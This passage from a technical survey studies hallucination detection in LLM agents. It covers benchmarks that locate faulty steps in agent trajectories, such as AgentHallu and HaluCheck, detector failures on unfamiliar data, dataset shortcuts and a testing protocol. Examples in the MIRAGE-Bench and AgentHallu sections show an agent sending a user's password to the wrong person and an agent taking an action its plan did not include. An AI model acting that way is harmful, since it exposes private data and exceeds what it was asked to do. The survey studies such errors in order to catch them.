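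Four of the five statements are false, but only step 2 misrepresents what the agent read. Comparing step 5 with the agent's own notes reveals no error. Comparing it with the help page reveals an error, but not where the error began. The developer needs to know where the error began because the agent calculates dates correctly but misreads help pages.

A step-by-step check reads the trajectory one step at a time and stops at the first error. Here it passes step 1, compares step 2 with the help page, correctly flags the 60 days and stops. If it overlooks the misreading, it may well pass the later steps too, since each follows from the ones before.

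A whole-trajectory check processes all five steps before it gives a verdict. It may detect that 2 December doesn't fit a 30-day limit, but then place the error at step 5, where the customer receives the wrong date, or step 3, where the date first appears.

The step-by-step check has a weakness of its own, because a false alarm on an early step hides a real error later on. If it flags a correct step with probability *f* and catches the error with probability *r*, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of naming the faulty step *t* is

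P = (1 − *f*)^(*t* − 1) · *r*

With *f* = 10% and *r* = 70%, the chance is 63% for an error in step 2 but 27% for one in step 10.

Judging only the final answer also misses false steps in trajectories that end correctly. *Tracing the Cascade* (Feng, Miao and colleagues, 2026) found that scientific agents often reach correct conclusions through flawed reasoning.

### AgentHallu

*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, January 2026) introduced a benchmark that tests whether language models can identify the step responsible for a wrong answer. Its 693 trajectories come from seven agent frameworks, run mostly with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on questions about general knowledge, science, maths, everyday assistance and tool use. The trajectories average 7.6 steps, and 443 of them end in a wrong answer and 250 in a correct one.

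Liu and colleagues removed runs that ended without an answer and runs with only one or two steps. They also removed runs on which four judge models fully agreed, which makes the benchmark harder than ordinary use. Those four judges, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B, are also among the 13 models tested, so their scores apply only to runs on which they had not all agreed.

The responsible step is the earliest one whose correction would make the final answer right. If *y*(τ) is the answer of trajectory τ, *y*\* is the correct answer, and τ(*t*) is the trajectory that results when someone corrects step *t* and lets the agent continue, then

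*t*\* = min { *t* : *y*(τ) ≠ *y*\* and *y*(τ(*t*)) = *y*\* }

In the kettle example, correcting the date in step 5 would also give the customer the right answer, but the rule selects step 2 because it comes first.

Ten annotators with graduate-level training applied this rule by reading the trajectories. Two language models with access to the correct answer each wrote a worked solution. A model then used a solution to suggest which step was at fault, and the annotators checked whether that step introduced the false claim or inherited it. If it was inherited, they traced the claim back to its origin.

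Before discussing their labels, the annotators agreed 98.9% of the time on whether a trajectory contained an error, but only 77.9% of the time on which step was responsible. They then discussed each disagreement until everyone accepted the result. Some labels are therefore debatable, and even a very good judge might not match all of them.

#### Detecting an error and naming the step

The table shows results for models that read the whole trajectory at once. The last column covers only the 443 trajectories with a wrong answer, and a model that misses the error also fails to name the step.

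| Model | Correct verdicts on whether there is an error | Responsible step named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.6% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8% | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.7% | 36.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 33.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 65.5% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.4% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.7% | 21.2% |
| Average of all eight open models | 47.7% | 10.9% |
| Random guessing | 49.5% | 8.7% |

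The verdicts are weaker than they look, because a judge that flagged every trajectory would be right 63.9% of the time. GPT-5 beats that baseline by less than seven points, and every open model does worse. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Liu and colleagues describe five cases in detail, each with a different model as the judge. Three of the judges detected an error but located it at a later step than the annotators did. In one trajectory, the agent guessed in its first step that a paper's publisher was Elsevier and built the guess into its plan. Qwen3-32B selected step 4, where the agent presented Elsevier as its conclusion. In another, the agent took a false Olympic medal count from a search snippet in step 3, but Claude selected the final answer.

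How often models name the right step also depends on the kind of error. The last two columns show the average accuracy of the five proprietary models and the accuracy of random guessing.

| Category | Trajectories | What goes wrong | Proprietary models | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 118 | A wrong inference or calculation | 54.9% | 10.3% |
| Human interaction | 73 | The agent accepts a false claim from the user | 47.9% | 7.4% |
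| Retrieval | 82 | A poor search query, a false source or a misread source | 34.6% | 8.8% |
| Planning | 67 | An invented premise or an unsuitable subgoal | 26.9% | 9.6% |
| Tool use | 103 | A missing, unnecessary or conflicting call, or a wrong argument | 11.6% | 7.2% |

The judges located tool-use errors barely more often than guessing would. Claude did best, at 19.4%. The annotators agreed on the responsible step more often in tool-use tasks (85.4%) than in any other domain, so ambiguous labels can't be the main reason for the judges' poor results. But unlike the judges, the annotators knew the correct solution. An unnecessary call can return a normal result, so nothing in the trajectory looks false. In one example, an agent released a car's brake pedal although its plan didn't include this step, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found no error.

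### How much of the trajectory should a judge see?

Liu and colleagues also tried step-by-step prompting, in which the model reads the first step, then the first two, and so on. Each time, it decides whether the newest step contains a hallucination that could lead to a wrong answer. Each cell in the table gives the result for reading the whole trajectory at once, followed by the result for reading it step by step. The F1 score is the average of the scores for trajectories with an error and trajectories without one.

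| Model | F1 for detecting an error | Responsible step named | Tokens per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.2% / 68.5% | 32.7% / 42.7% | 7,426 / 25,454 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.1% / 51.1% | 19.0% / 35.9% | 6,494 / 11,457 |
| Qwen3-32B | 51.8% / 52.2% | 21.2% / 31.2% | 5,017 / 15,630 |

Step-by-step reading made all three models much better at identifying the step where the error occurred, but no better at detecting errors overall. The models had often picked a late step by mistake, and part of the gain may come simply from the reading order, since a model that has to judge step 2 before seeing step 5 can't pick step 5 instead.

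Across three models, accuracy in locating the faulty step fell from 29.9% for trajectories of up to five steps to 11.4% for those with 11 or more. Some of this drop is inevitable because longer trajectories have more steps to choose from.

A judge may therefore do better when it doesn't see the text that comes after the error. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, tested the effect of earlier text instead. They took 400 real conversations between people and chatbots from 2023, each with two questions and two answers, and found hallucinations in 31.4% of the answers. Six open models then judged the answers under two conditions. In one, they saw each answer with only its own question. In the other, they also saw the first exchange when they judged the second answer.

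The extra context lowered the F1 score of five models by about 1.5 to 3.5 points. Only Qwen3-32B improved, from 63.9% to 64.3%. Llama-3.1-8B caught more hallucinations with the context, 61.4% instead of 49.0%, but its precision fell from 54.4% to 39.5%, so the context mainly made it flag more answers, whether or not they were hallucinated. The effect on the second answers was probably larger than these figures, because the scores also include the first answers, which the models judged without context in both conditions.

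Despite these results, a judge may still need context from outside the step it is checking. Only 9 of the 251 hallucinations that Ren and colleagues found conflicted with their context, so the first exchange could rarely have helped reveal an error. In the kettle example, however, the help page is the only evidence against the 60 days, so a judge needs that page but not everything else the agent has read.

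### HaluCheck: detecting, locating and correcting

Annotators have to work out which step caused a natural error, but whoever plants an error knows where it is. Qiu and colleagues used this advantage in HaluCheck, a benchmark with about 42,000 pairs of correct and false examples in English and Chinese. The text part consists of altered Wikipedia passages and answers to factual questions, along with descriptions of invented people, places and things.

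For the agent part, Qiu and colleagues had a language model change one turn of a real trajectory and then rewrite the later turns to match. In one example, a database query returns an author ID of 5, but in the altered turn the agent reports it as 8. Like the kettle trajectory, the result has one false step followed by steps that are consistent with it. In a manual check of 100 examples per language, 92% of the changes to English trajectories were valid, and 84% of the changes to Chinese ones.

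Qiu and colleagues tested 14 models on balanced sets and gave half a point for the answer "uncertain". These are the results of four models in English:

| Model | Text: accuracy at detecting an error | Text: F1 for locating it | Text: located errors corrected | Agent: accuracy at detecting an error | Agent: first faulty turn named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 73.0% | 86.0% | 72.3% | 76.2% |
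| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1% | 47.0% | 64.6% | 65.8% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 42.9% | 63.8% | 72.4% | 73.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.8% | 23.7% | 21.1% | 52.8% | 54.3% |

On text, most models were much worse at finding the false words than at noticing that something was wrong. The correction rates seem high only because they exclude errors the model failed to locate. Averaged over all models and both languages, the models located 41.5% of the false spans and corrected 47.1% of those, so they repaired only about one planted error in four or five.

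The last column has a similar limitation, since it covers only the faulty trajectories that the model flagged. If a model flags 80% of faulty trajectories and names the right turn in 76% of those, it names the right turn in 61% of all faulty trajectories. Gemini's 76.2% therefore can't be compared with the 41.1% that an older Gemini model reached on AgentHallu, where missed errors count as failures.

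Chinese trajectories were much harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 64.6% accuracy, but the other 13 models scored between 45.6% and 54.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The hardest type of error differs between the two benchmarks. In HaluCheck, models on average flagged 82.4% of trajectories with a tool-use error and 83.9% of those with a misread result, but only 73.3% of those with a planning error. In AgentHallu, tool-use errors were the hardest to locate by a wide margin. This is probably because the category covers different errors in each benchmark. A planted tool-use error in HaluCheck is usually a visibly wrong name or argument, while AgentHallu also includes calls that the agent should have made but didn't.

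Qiu and colleagues consider HaluCheck a useful proxy for natural errors. They compared the 14 models' scores on its English trajectories with the same models' scores on AgentHallu. Recall correlated strongly, at 0.87, so models that flag many planted errors also flag many natural ones. But accuracy correlated at only 0.17, which is not statistically significant. The most accurate model on HaluCheck may therefore not be the best choice for real trajectories.

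### Benchmarks that assign blame differently

A benchmark may label a single action instead of searching for the origin of an error. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) freezes a trajectory just before a point where agents tend to hallucinate and prompts the model under test for its next action. A judge model then checks whether that action contradicts the instructions, the agent's history or its current observations. Every model starts from the same situation, so the test is easy to repeat, but it can't show how an error spreads afterwards.

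Zhang and colleagues also separate hallucinated actions from actions that are just wrong. In one case, an agent has to send Mike and Mark their passwords. After messaging Mike, it tries to open a chat with Mark but uses the wrong form of the click command, so Mike's chat stays open. The agent assumes the click worked and sends Mark's password to Mike. Zhang and colleagues attribute the bad click to a lack of knowledge about web pages and count only the second message as a hallucination, because it contradicts what the agent could see. Under the AgentHallu rule, the click would presumably be the responsible step, since correcting it would have prevented the leak. Both labels are useful, because the developer could fix the click command or make the agent check which chat is open.

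Steps that inherit an error can also have their own label. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examined six systems that plan searches, read the results and write a report. The study split each trajectory into single claims and planned actions, and labelled an action "propagation" if it looked sensible but built on an earlier false claim. Two annotators labelled about 8,800 of these claims and actions in 20 trajectories and agreed well, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.83.

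On 100 tasks chosen because they provoke hallucinations, 22% to 32% of claims were fabricated or cited the wrong source, depending on the system. Propagation affected only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned actions in the five systems with visible plans, yet Zhan and colleagues count it among the main causes of failure. The low rate is weak support for that conclusion. They could still be right, because one misguided search can spoil a whole report, and their measure doesn't include later claims that rest on earlier false ones.

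### Correcting a step and running the agent again

The AgentHallu definition asks what would have happened if the agent had got a step right. Feng and colleagues tested this directly, using 141 failed attempts by an agent to answer questions about proteins:

1. A validator model compared the claims in each step with scientific papers and web pages, and listed those that several sources refuted.
2. A planner model chose one or more of these claims and replaced them with the correct information, leaving the rest of the trajectory unchanged.
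3. The agent continued from the edited step, with everything before it frozen.
4. If the new answer was right, the edited claims counted as the root cause. If not, the planner tried other claims until it ran out of attempts.

This repaired 65 of the 141 failures, or 46%. The agent recovered in 33 of 68 cases where it had found the right evidence but connected it wrongly to the answer, and in 13 of 36 cases where it had relied on a false fact. Feng and colleagues conclude that false facts are harder to repair because later steps build on them, but with so few cases, the difference could be due to chance.

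A successful rerun doesn't prove that the edited claim caused the failure. The agent might have succeeded without the edit, especially over several attempts, so a convincing test needs reruns with the original text, as it does when a passage is removed. The rerun may also succeed because the corrected claim gives away the answer.

The 76 unrepaired failures raise a problem for any benchmark that attributes each failure to one step. Some may have contained several independent errors, so that no single correction would have been enough. In those cases, no step would meet the AgentHallu definition, although AgentHallu's annotators named one for every wrong answer.

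### What the labels reveal about the source

Most of these labels describe where in the agent's work an error occurred or what it contradicts, but they seldom show whether the false claim came from the context or the weights.

| Label | What it reveals about the source | What it leaves mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Human interaction (AgentHallu) | The false claim came from the user, and so from the context | Little |
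| Retrieval (AgentHallu) | The error arose during a search | False sources that the agent read correctly, and correct sources that it misread |
| Planning (AgentHallu) | The agent started from a bad premise or subgoal | Recalled, invented and misread premises |
| Reasoning (AgentHallu) | The agent drew a wrong conclusion | Calculation errors and false facts from the weights |
| Tool use (AgentHallu and HaluCheck) | The call doesn't fit the task | Remembered interfaces, invented values and misread requests |
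| Perception (HaluCheck) | The agent's report contradicts a tool result | Misreadings and recalled facts that override the result |
| Fabrication (Zhan and colleagues) | The recorded documents don't support the claim | False claims and true facts from the weights |

AgentHallu's subcategories separate some of these cases, such as false sources from misread ones. The distinction affects the remedy, because rereading a false source wouldn't help. AgentHallu doesn't make a similar distinction for planning errors. The guess about Elsevier probably came from the weights, but a premise the agent had misread in the question could receive the same label.

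HaluCheck can't show where errors originate either, because a language model planted its errors on request. Its labels do identify the right ground truth, which is facts about the world for the text part and the trajectory for the agent part.

Finding the responsible step still makes the source easier to find, because a context search has to start where the claim first appeared. In the kettle trajectory, a search at step 2 would find a help page that allows 30 days and nothing that mentions 60. A closed-book test could then show whether the model tends to give 60 days as a return period.

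## Testing whether a detector works on data it was not trained on

Suppose the shop installs a hallucination detector trained on news summaries and trivia answers, then uses it on order records, refund calls and a returns policy. Researchers would call the shop's data out-of-distribution, meaning it comes from a dataset, task, model or domain outside the detector's training data.

Developers usually test a detector on examples they set aside from the same dataset. This catches a detector that has only memorized its training examples. But the training and test examples share topics, prompts and a labelling method, so a detector that relies on any of these can do well in the test and still fail in deployment.

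### New topics and tasks

The most useful layer for a probe may change with the topic. Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues therefore designed a probe that reads every layer, which they describe in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025). Their method, CLAP, has four steps:

1. It takes the hidden state of the answer's last token from each layer.
2. It shortens each hidden state to 128 numbers.
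3. It treats the shortened states as a sequence, and a small transformer learns how much attention to give each layer.
4. A linear classifier turns the result into a score.

Suresh and colleagues tested CLAP on twenty pairs of training and test sets, drawn from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and three sets of Wikidata questions about cities, players' birth dates and film casts. The models had no documents, so the answers came from their weights. On average, CLAP's AUC was between 0.9% and 6.3% higher than that of a probe on the last layer, depending on the model. They conclude that CLAP stays highly reliable on unfamiliar data.

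Relative gains can't support that conclusion, because a 5% gain on an AUC of 0.55 only raises it to 0.58. The few absolute scores reported are mixed. For Llama-7B, CLAP trained on TriviaQA had an AUC of 0.820 on TriviaQA but 0.574 on the city questions. A simpler probe that joins the layers without attention did equally well on the city questions, at 0.575. For Gemma-2B, CLAP's AUC was higher on the city questions (0.790) than on TriviaQA (0.763). It's unclear why the two models differ so much.

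Moving from mathematics to code is a bigger change than moving between sets of trivia questions. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained a detector on maths solutions and then tested it on programs. They count a token as hallucinated if it belongs to a wrong step or result. Language models supplied the training labels:

1. GPT-4o-mini wrote two solutions to each problem.
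2. Four other models, the critics, each marked the wrong passages several times.
3. If critic *k* marked token *i* in a share *aᵢₖ* of its attempts, the token's label was *aᵢ* = Σ *wₖaᵢₖ*. The weights *wₖ* sum to 1, and Min and colleagues chose them to bring the labels as close as possible to reference labels on a small validation set.
4. A Qwen3 model learned to predict the label of each token. Wrong tokens are rare, so errors on them counted for more in the loss.

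GPT-5 and o3 labelled the maths test solutions, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the test programs. Human raters rated the labels above 4.5 out of 5 on average.

The largest detector, with 8 billion parameters, had a token F1 of 64.6% on faulty maths solutions but only 49.4% and 41.3% on two sets of programming problems. Training on maths and code together raised the programming scores to 73.6% and 70.2% without lowering the maths score, so the lack of code in its training data probably explains most of the gap. The extra training also raised the share of tokens it wrongly flagged in correct programs from about 1% to between 5% and 6%.

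Min and colleagues also tried merging the weights of separate maths and code detectors, which takes less compute. Simple averaging worked nearly as well on code but cut the maths score to 48.8%.

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports the steepest drop. A linear probe trained on Llama-2-7B's hidden states for RAGTruth had an AUC of 0.795 on that dataset but 0.514 on SQuAD, whose questions are also about supplied passages. A probe trained on SQuAD scored 0.686 there and 0.448 on RAGTruth.

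### Longer answers and other writers

Obeso and colleagues' probes for invented entities did worse on long answers when they were trained only on short ones. Length can also be a misleading cue. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) ranked RAGTruth's answers by length alone, which gave an AUC of 0.712 for question answering but about 0.5 for summaries and descriptions of businesses. A detector that had learned to flag long answers would therefore look useful on question answering but fail on the other two tasks.

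Rathmayr and colleagues mainly studied what happens when a different model writes the answers. Like O'Neill and colleagues, they used a separate observer model to read the finished answers. They averaged its hidden states over the answer's tokens at a middle layer, reduced the average to 512 numbers and passed these to a linear classifier. With four observers of 3 to 14 billion parameters, this method had an AUC of 0.879 to 0.894 on answers by six other models. Leaving one of the six out of the training data lowered the AUC by only about 0.02. Obeso and colleagues' probes also transferred well between models.

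A detector's ranking of answers transfers better than its threshold. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the best observer's F1 was 0.763 over all answers, but it fell to about 0.40 for two of the six models, which hallucinated in only about 10% of their answers. Some of this drop is unavoidable when errors are rare.

Min and colleagues trained a detector on GPT-4o-mini's maths solutions. Its F1 was 64.6% on that model's solutions but only 41.4% on Gemini 2.0 Flash's. Adding Gemini's solutions to the training data raised the Gemini score only to 42.5%, so a lack of Gemini examples can't be the main cause of the gap. Gemini's mistakes may be harder to find.

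### Other sources of knowledge, tools and trajectories

A detector can also fail when claims come from a different source than the claims it was trained on. Ridder and colleagues trained RAGognizer on context errors, and it did far worse when the model answered without context. Brink and colleagues' source probes transferred well to SQuAD and WebQuestions, but each dataset offers only one source.

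There is less evidence on whether detectors work with new tools. Noël and colleagues trained detectors on single tool calls and tested them on BFCL tasks with several calls. The tools presumably changed too, so the test can't separate the effect of new tools from the effect of more calls. The closest evidence on longer trajectories comes from prompted judges, which located the faulty step less often in AgentHallu's longer runs.

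The table collects these results. Scores are AUC unless marked otherwise.

| What changes | Detector | Model that wrote the answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic: TriviaQA to cities | CLAP | Llama-7B | 0.820 | 0.574 |
| Topic: TriviaQA to cities | CLAP | Gemma-2B | 0.763 | 0.790 |
| Task: maths to code | Token detector by Min and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 64.6% (F1) | 41.3% to 49.4% (F1) |
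| Dataset: RAGTruth to SQuAD | Linear probe by Dubanowska and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 0.795 | 0.514 |
| Training answers: long to short, tested on long | Linear probe by Obeso and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | About 0.75 |
| Writer: GPT-4o-mini to Gemini 2.0 Flash | Token detector by Min and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash (after) | 64.6% (F1) | 41.4% (F1) |
| Writer: one of six left out of training | Observer probe by Rathmayr and colleagues | Six RAGTruth models | 0.88 to 0.89 for all six | About 0.02 lower |
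| Source: context that agrees with the weights to no context | RAGognizer | Several | 0.961 | 0.693 |
| Tool calls: one to several | Hidden-state probe by Noël and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.848 | 0.679 |
| Trajectory: up to 5 steps to 11 or more | Three prompted judges on AgentHallu | Mostly GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 29.9% of steps located | 11.4% of steps located |

### The shortcut in RAGTruth

A detector's high score may be misleading even on familiar data, as Dubanowska and colleagues showed for RAGTruth. In one of RAGTruth's three tasks, models describe a business from structured data. One restaurant's record lists "WiFi: no", but the model's description includes free WiFi.

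Hallucinations are much more common in the business descriptions than in the other two tasks. Dubanowska and colleagues therefore built a naive classifier that flags every business description and passes everything else. It never looks at whether an answer is right. Here are the counts for Llama-2-7B's test answers, calculated from their results:

| Task | Hallucinated | Correct | Naive classifier |
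|---|---|---|---|
| Business descriptions | 123 | 27 | Flags all |
| Question answering | 52 | 98 | Passes all |
| Summaries | 51 | 99 | Passes all |
| Total | 226 | 224 | |

The classifier catches 123 of 226 hallucinated answers (54.4%) and wrongly flags 27 of 224 correct ones (12.1%). For a detector that gives only yes-or-no verdicts, the AUC is the average of the recall and the share of correct answers it passes:

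AUC = (0.544 + 0.879) / 2 ≈ 0.712

*ReDeEP*, which compares a model's use of the context with its use of stored knowledge, scored 0.733 or 0.746, depending on the version. SAPLMA, a probe on hidden states, scored 0.704. On Llama-2-13B's answers, the naive classifier scored 0.809 and *ReDeEP* scored 0.818 or 0.824.

The business records are in JSON, a data format full of braces and quotation marks. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a probe to tell from Llama-2-7B's hidden states whether a prompt belonged to this task, and its AUC was 1.0. The detectors could therefore use the task as a shortcut, though this result doesn't prove that they do.

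Testing each task separately removes the shortcut:

| Detector, on Llama-2-7B | Business descriptions | Question answering | Summaries | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ReDeEP* | 0.395 | 0.636 | 0.577 | 0.732 |
| SAPLMA | 0.548 | 0.570 | 0.596 | 0.749 |
| Linear probe | 0.656 | 0.690 | 0.638 | 0.795 |

All three detectors have a higher AUC overall than on any single task. This is possible because the overall AUC also compares answers from different tasks. A detector that generally scores business descriptions higher than summaries will rank most hallucinated descriptions above correct summaries, even if it can't tell a hallucinated description from a correct one.

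The simple linear probe beat *ReDeEP* on every task for Llama-2-7B. For Llama-3-8B, the probe did better on question answering but slightly worse on the other two tasks. Dubanowska and colleagues report results from the probe's best layer, which may slightly overstate its performance. They found no method that was consistently best.

#### Scores on new data

On new tasks and datasets, nearly every method performed close to chance. Linear probes trained on one RAGTruth task and tested on another had an AUC between 0.446 and 0.560 for Llama-2-7B. *ReDeEP* needs no labels to train a probe, but its settings must be tuned to the dataset. For Llama-3-8B, it scored 0.622 on Dolly, another dataset of answers from documents, when its settings were chosen on Dolly, but 0.501 when they were chosen on RAGTruth. *LUMINA*, a more recent detector that also compares context with stored knowledge, gives this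 need for tuning as a reason earlier methods generalize poorly.

Some of the linear probes' AUCs may exaggerate the failure. A probe's AUC usually equals its average recall over the two classes, which suggests that Dubanowska and colleagues calculated it from yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores. If a probe's scores all rose on new data so that it flagged every answer, this method would give it an AUC of 0.5, even if its scores still ranked wrong answers above correct ones. Another of their classifiers flagged every answer on several new tasks and received exactly 0.5. Some of these detectors might have worked with a new threshold.

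This can't explain all the failures. SAPLMA's AUC doesn't follow the same pattern, and SAPLMA still scored only 0.552 after moving from RAGTruth to SQuAD. *ReDeEP* scored 0.516 on SQuAD, but it did no better in the test within SQuAD, so that result is little evidence about transfer.

#### Their guidelines

Dubanowska and colleagues recommend starting with a precise definition of hallucination, followed by five checks:

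1. Compare the detector with naive classifiers that use obvious features of the training data, such as the task.
2. Compare it with simple linear probes.
3. Train or tune it on one dataset and test it on another, even if it needs no labels.
4. Check that its verdicts follow basic logic. If it accepts a statement, it should reject the negation. Earlier researchers had found that SAPLMA's accuracy fell to chance when they negated sentences.
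5. Have it mark the wrong part of the answer instead of judging only the whole.

They also suggest working on narrower problems instead of a detector for all hallucinations, such as whether a model has learned about a particular entity, or how it switches between using the context and using its weights. They acknowledge that some methods may transfer well between particular datasets, so their results don't show that general detection is impossible.

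### Does the detector use the context?

Even a detector that passes a test within one task may not be comparing the answer with the context. If the agent claims that shipping cost $9.60 when the order record lists $6.90, nobody can tell from the sentence alone that it is wrong. A detector that reliably separated such false charges from correct ones without seeing any order records would have to be using something else, such as a difference in wording.

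Magata and Shimomura, in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, turned this idea into an audit, which they presented at the ICML conference in 2026. A model reads a finished answer under three conditions, and a probe tries to classify the answer from the model's internal states each time:

| What the model reads | What a probe could use |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | Wording, or facts in the model's weights |
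| The question and the answer | Also whether the answer fits the question |
| The question, the context and the answer | Also whether the context supports the answer |

If the score is nearly the same in the first and last conditions, the probe has gained little from the context. It may still be a useful classifier on that dataset, but the result is not evidence that it checks answers against documents.

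In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote false answers to match existing questions, contexts and correct answers. The answer alone was almost as good as all three texts together. On PHANTOM, a set of questions about long financial documents, a probe reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.97 with all three. The answer alone supplied 80.6% of the improvement over guessing. If half of the answers had been hallucinated, guessing would score 0.5 and the answer alone about 0.88:

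0.5 + 0.806 × (0.97 − 0.5) ≈ 0.88

The context therefore contributed something on PHANTOM. The answer alone was much less informative on TruthfulQA, where people wrote the answers and there was no context. Fluent false answers written by a language model may have telltale features that those written by people lack.

Magata and Shimomura also ran two controls, one with shuffled labels and one with the answers replaced by hashes, presumably meaningless codes. The results suggest that the probe succeeded because of the natural wording of the answers and not because of a fault in the experiment.

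A detector that scores well when given only the answer isn't always using a shortcut. A model that reads "UPS started in 1919" may detect the error because its weights contain the correct date. Luo and colleagues similarly found cases where a probe could judge an answer without the question. The answer-only audit is therefore easiest to interpret for facts the model can't have learned, such as a customer's shipping charge.

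A detector can also use the question itself to predict whether an answer is hallucinated. *Quantifying genuine awareness in hallucination prediction* (2025) estimates how much of a detector's score comes from the question and concludes that existing detectors rely on it heavily. For example, a detector that mainly recognizes obscure subjects may fail on a new dataset where all the subjects are equally obscure.

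Some benchmarks put the correct and the false answer into the same prompt. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found this in four of the six datasets it examined. On one of them, HaluEval, a score based only on the similarity between the two texts, without access to a model, had an AUC of 0.98. Across the four datasets, this score accounted for 81% of the variation in the detectors' results.

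### Why the studies disagree

Two studies got very different results even though both used the same dataset, RAGTruth. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 detectors on it, and all of them scored between 0.43 and 0.57. Rathmayr and colleagues reached 0.88 to 0.89 with a linear classifier on averaged hidden states, although one of the 22 detectors was of much the same kind.

One likely reason is the amount of training data. Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090 answers, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained on about 400 (80% of 500). Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe, DRIFT, takes 49,164 numbers per answer as input, more than a hundred times the number of training examples, so it could easily memorize them. Rathmayr and colleagues' probes also overfitted until the team limited the inputs to 512 or penalized large weights more strongly.

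The test set was also small, with about 31 hallucinated and 69 correct answers, so a detector that guesses could get an AUC anywhere from about 0.38 to 0.62. But a detector with a true AUC of 0.88 would very rarely score below 0.57, so chance can't explain the gap. The small amount of training data can't fully explain it either, because two of the probes reached about 0.91 on HaluBench, another question-answering dataset, with just as few examples.

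#### Shortcuts

Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe their RAGTruth sample as news and question answering, so it may leave out the business descriptions, which would remove the task shortcut. But the shortcut can't explain Rathmayr and colleagues' high scores, because they also scored well within each task, with an AUC of 0.861 to 0.880 on business descriptions, 0.858 to 0.870 on questions and 0.770 to 0.838 on summaries. *SIRIN* (2026), a toolkit for detecting context errors, reports similar scores for its best probes.

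A detector may have a second shortcut within each task, because the six models hallucinate at very different rates. In the business descriptions, the rates are 26% for GPT-3.5 and 28% for GPT-4, but 84% to 95% for the four open models. A rule that flags every description by an open model would have an AUC of about 0.82, calculated from these rates with equal numbers of answers per model. The same rule would score about 0.69 on questions and 0.68 on summaries.

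An observer could pick up differences in style between the models. The probes beat this rule, but only by 0.04 to 0.06 on the business descriptions. Their small loss when a model is left out of training is better evidence, if the test covers only that model's answers. Recognizing the writer can't help when the same model wrote every answer.

#### Variety of training data

Adding code to the training data greatly improved the token detector on code. Training on long answers improved Obeso and colleagues' probes on long answers without making them much worse on short ones. So varied training data helps when it covers the kind of data the detector will later be used on. The maths solutions by Gemini show that it doesn't always help.

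Variety in the training data may also explain part of the difference between the results of Dubanowska and colleagues, who trained a separate probe on each model's answers, and those of Rathmayr and colleagues, who trained on all six models together. But the leave-one-out test by Rathmayr and colleagues changed only which model wrote the answers. The prompts still came from the same three tasks, and the labels from the same annotation project.

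#### Kinds of label

In RAGTruth, people marked every unsupported piece of text. For SQuAD, Dubanowska and colleagues had Llama-3-70B compare each answer with a reference answer. If a model names the right city and adds a detail that the source passage doesn't mention, RAGTruth's annotators would mark the detail, but a judge looking for the right city might well accept the answer. Even a perfect detector of unsupported text would then be marked wrong on SQuAD for flagging the detail.

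Obeso and colleagues, by contrast, used the same labelling procedure for their long general answers and their medical ones. Consistent labels make good transfer easier to achieve, but that transfer is then weaker evidence that the detector will work for a user who defines errors differently.

#### Source of knowledge

RAGognizer's results show that detection gets harder when a detector moves from context errors to recall errors. Yet keeping the knowledge source the same doesn't guarantee that a detector will transfer. CLAP trained and tested its detector on answers from the model's weights, and the detector still nearly failed on Llama-7B's city questions. The probes that moved from RAGTruth to SQuAD also kept the same source, since the answers in both datasets were about supplied passages.

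How much a detector's performance drops on new data seems to fit best with how many things change at once. Detectors often still work on text from a new writer if the tasks and labels stay the same. A new dataset usually changes the topic, prompts, answer length and labelling together. Rathmayr and colleagues mention that the performance of HalluRAG, an earlier set of probes for answers based on documents, also dropped sharply in such a test. For an agent, the tools and the trajectory length change as well.

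### A test protocol

A developer who wants to know whether a detector will work at the shop can test it as follows:

1. Split the data by template, tool and source. If a prompt template, a tool or a document appears in training, none of the examples that use it should appear in the test. All steps of one trajectory should stay together too, because later steps repeat earlier ones.
2. Hold out at least one whole dataset, and don't use it to choose layers, thresholds or other settings.
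3. Compare the detector with naive rules that use only the task, the tool, the length of the answer or the model that wrote it.
4. Run the answer-only control. Train and test the detector on the answer alone, then add the question and finally the context.
5. Run the shuffled-label control. Assign the training labels at random, train again and repeat this many times.
6. Report the recall at a fixed false positive rate, separately for claims from the context and claims from the weights.

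To apply the first step to the refund agent, the developer could train the detector on calls to `get_order` and `get_policy` and keep all calls to `issue_refund` for the test. A random split would put refund calls in both the training and test sets, and the detector could learn that refund calls are usually wrong and flag them without checking the amount.

With shuffled labels, the AUC should average about 0.5. If it is clearly higher, information about the test labels has probably leaked into the training, or the developer has chosen settings by looking at the test results. The spread of the shuffled scores shows how large a score chance can produce. Hussain and Kantarcioglu checked their highest scores this way, shuffling the labels 30 times.

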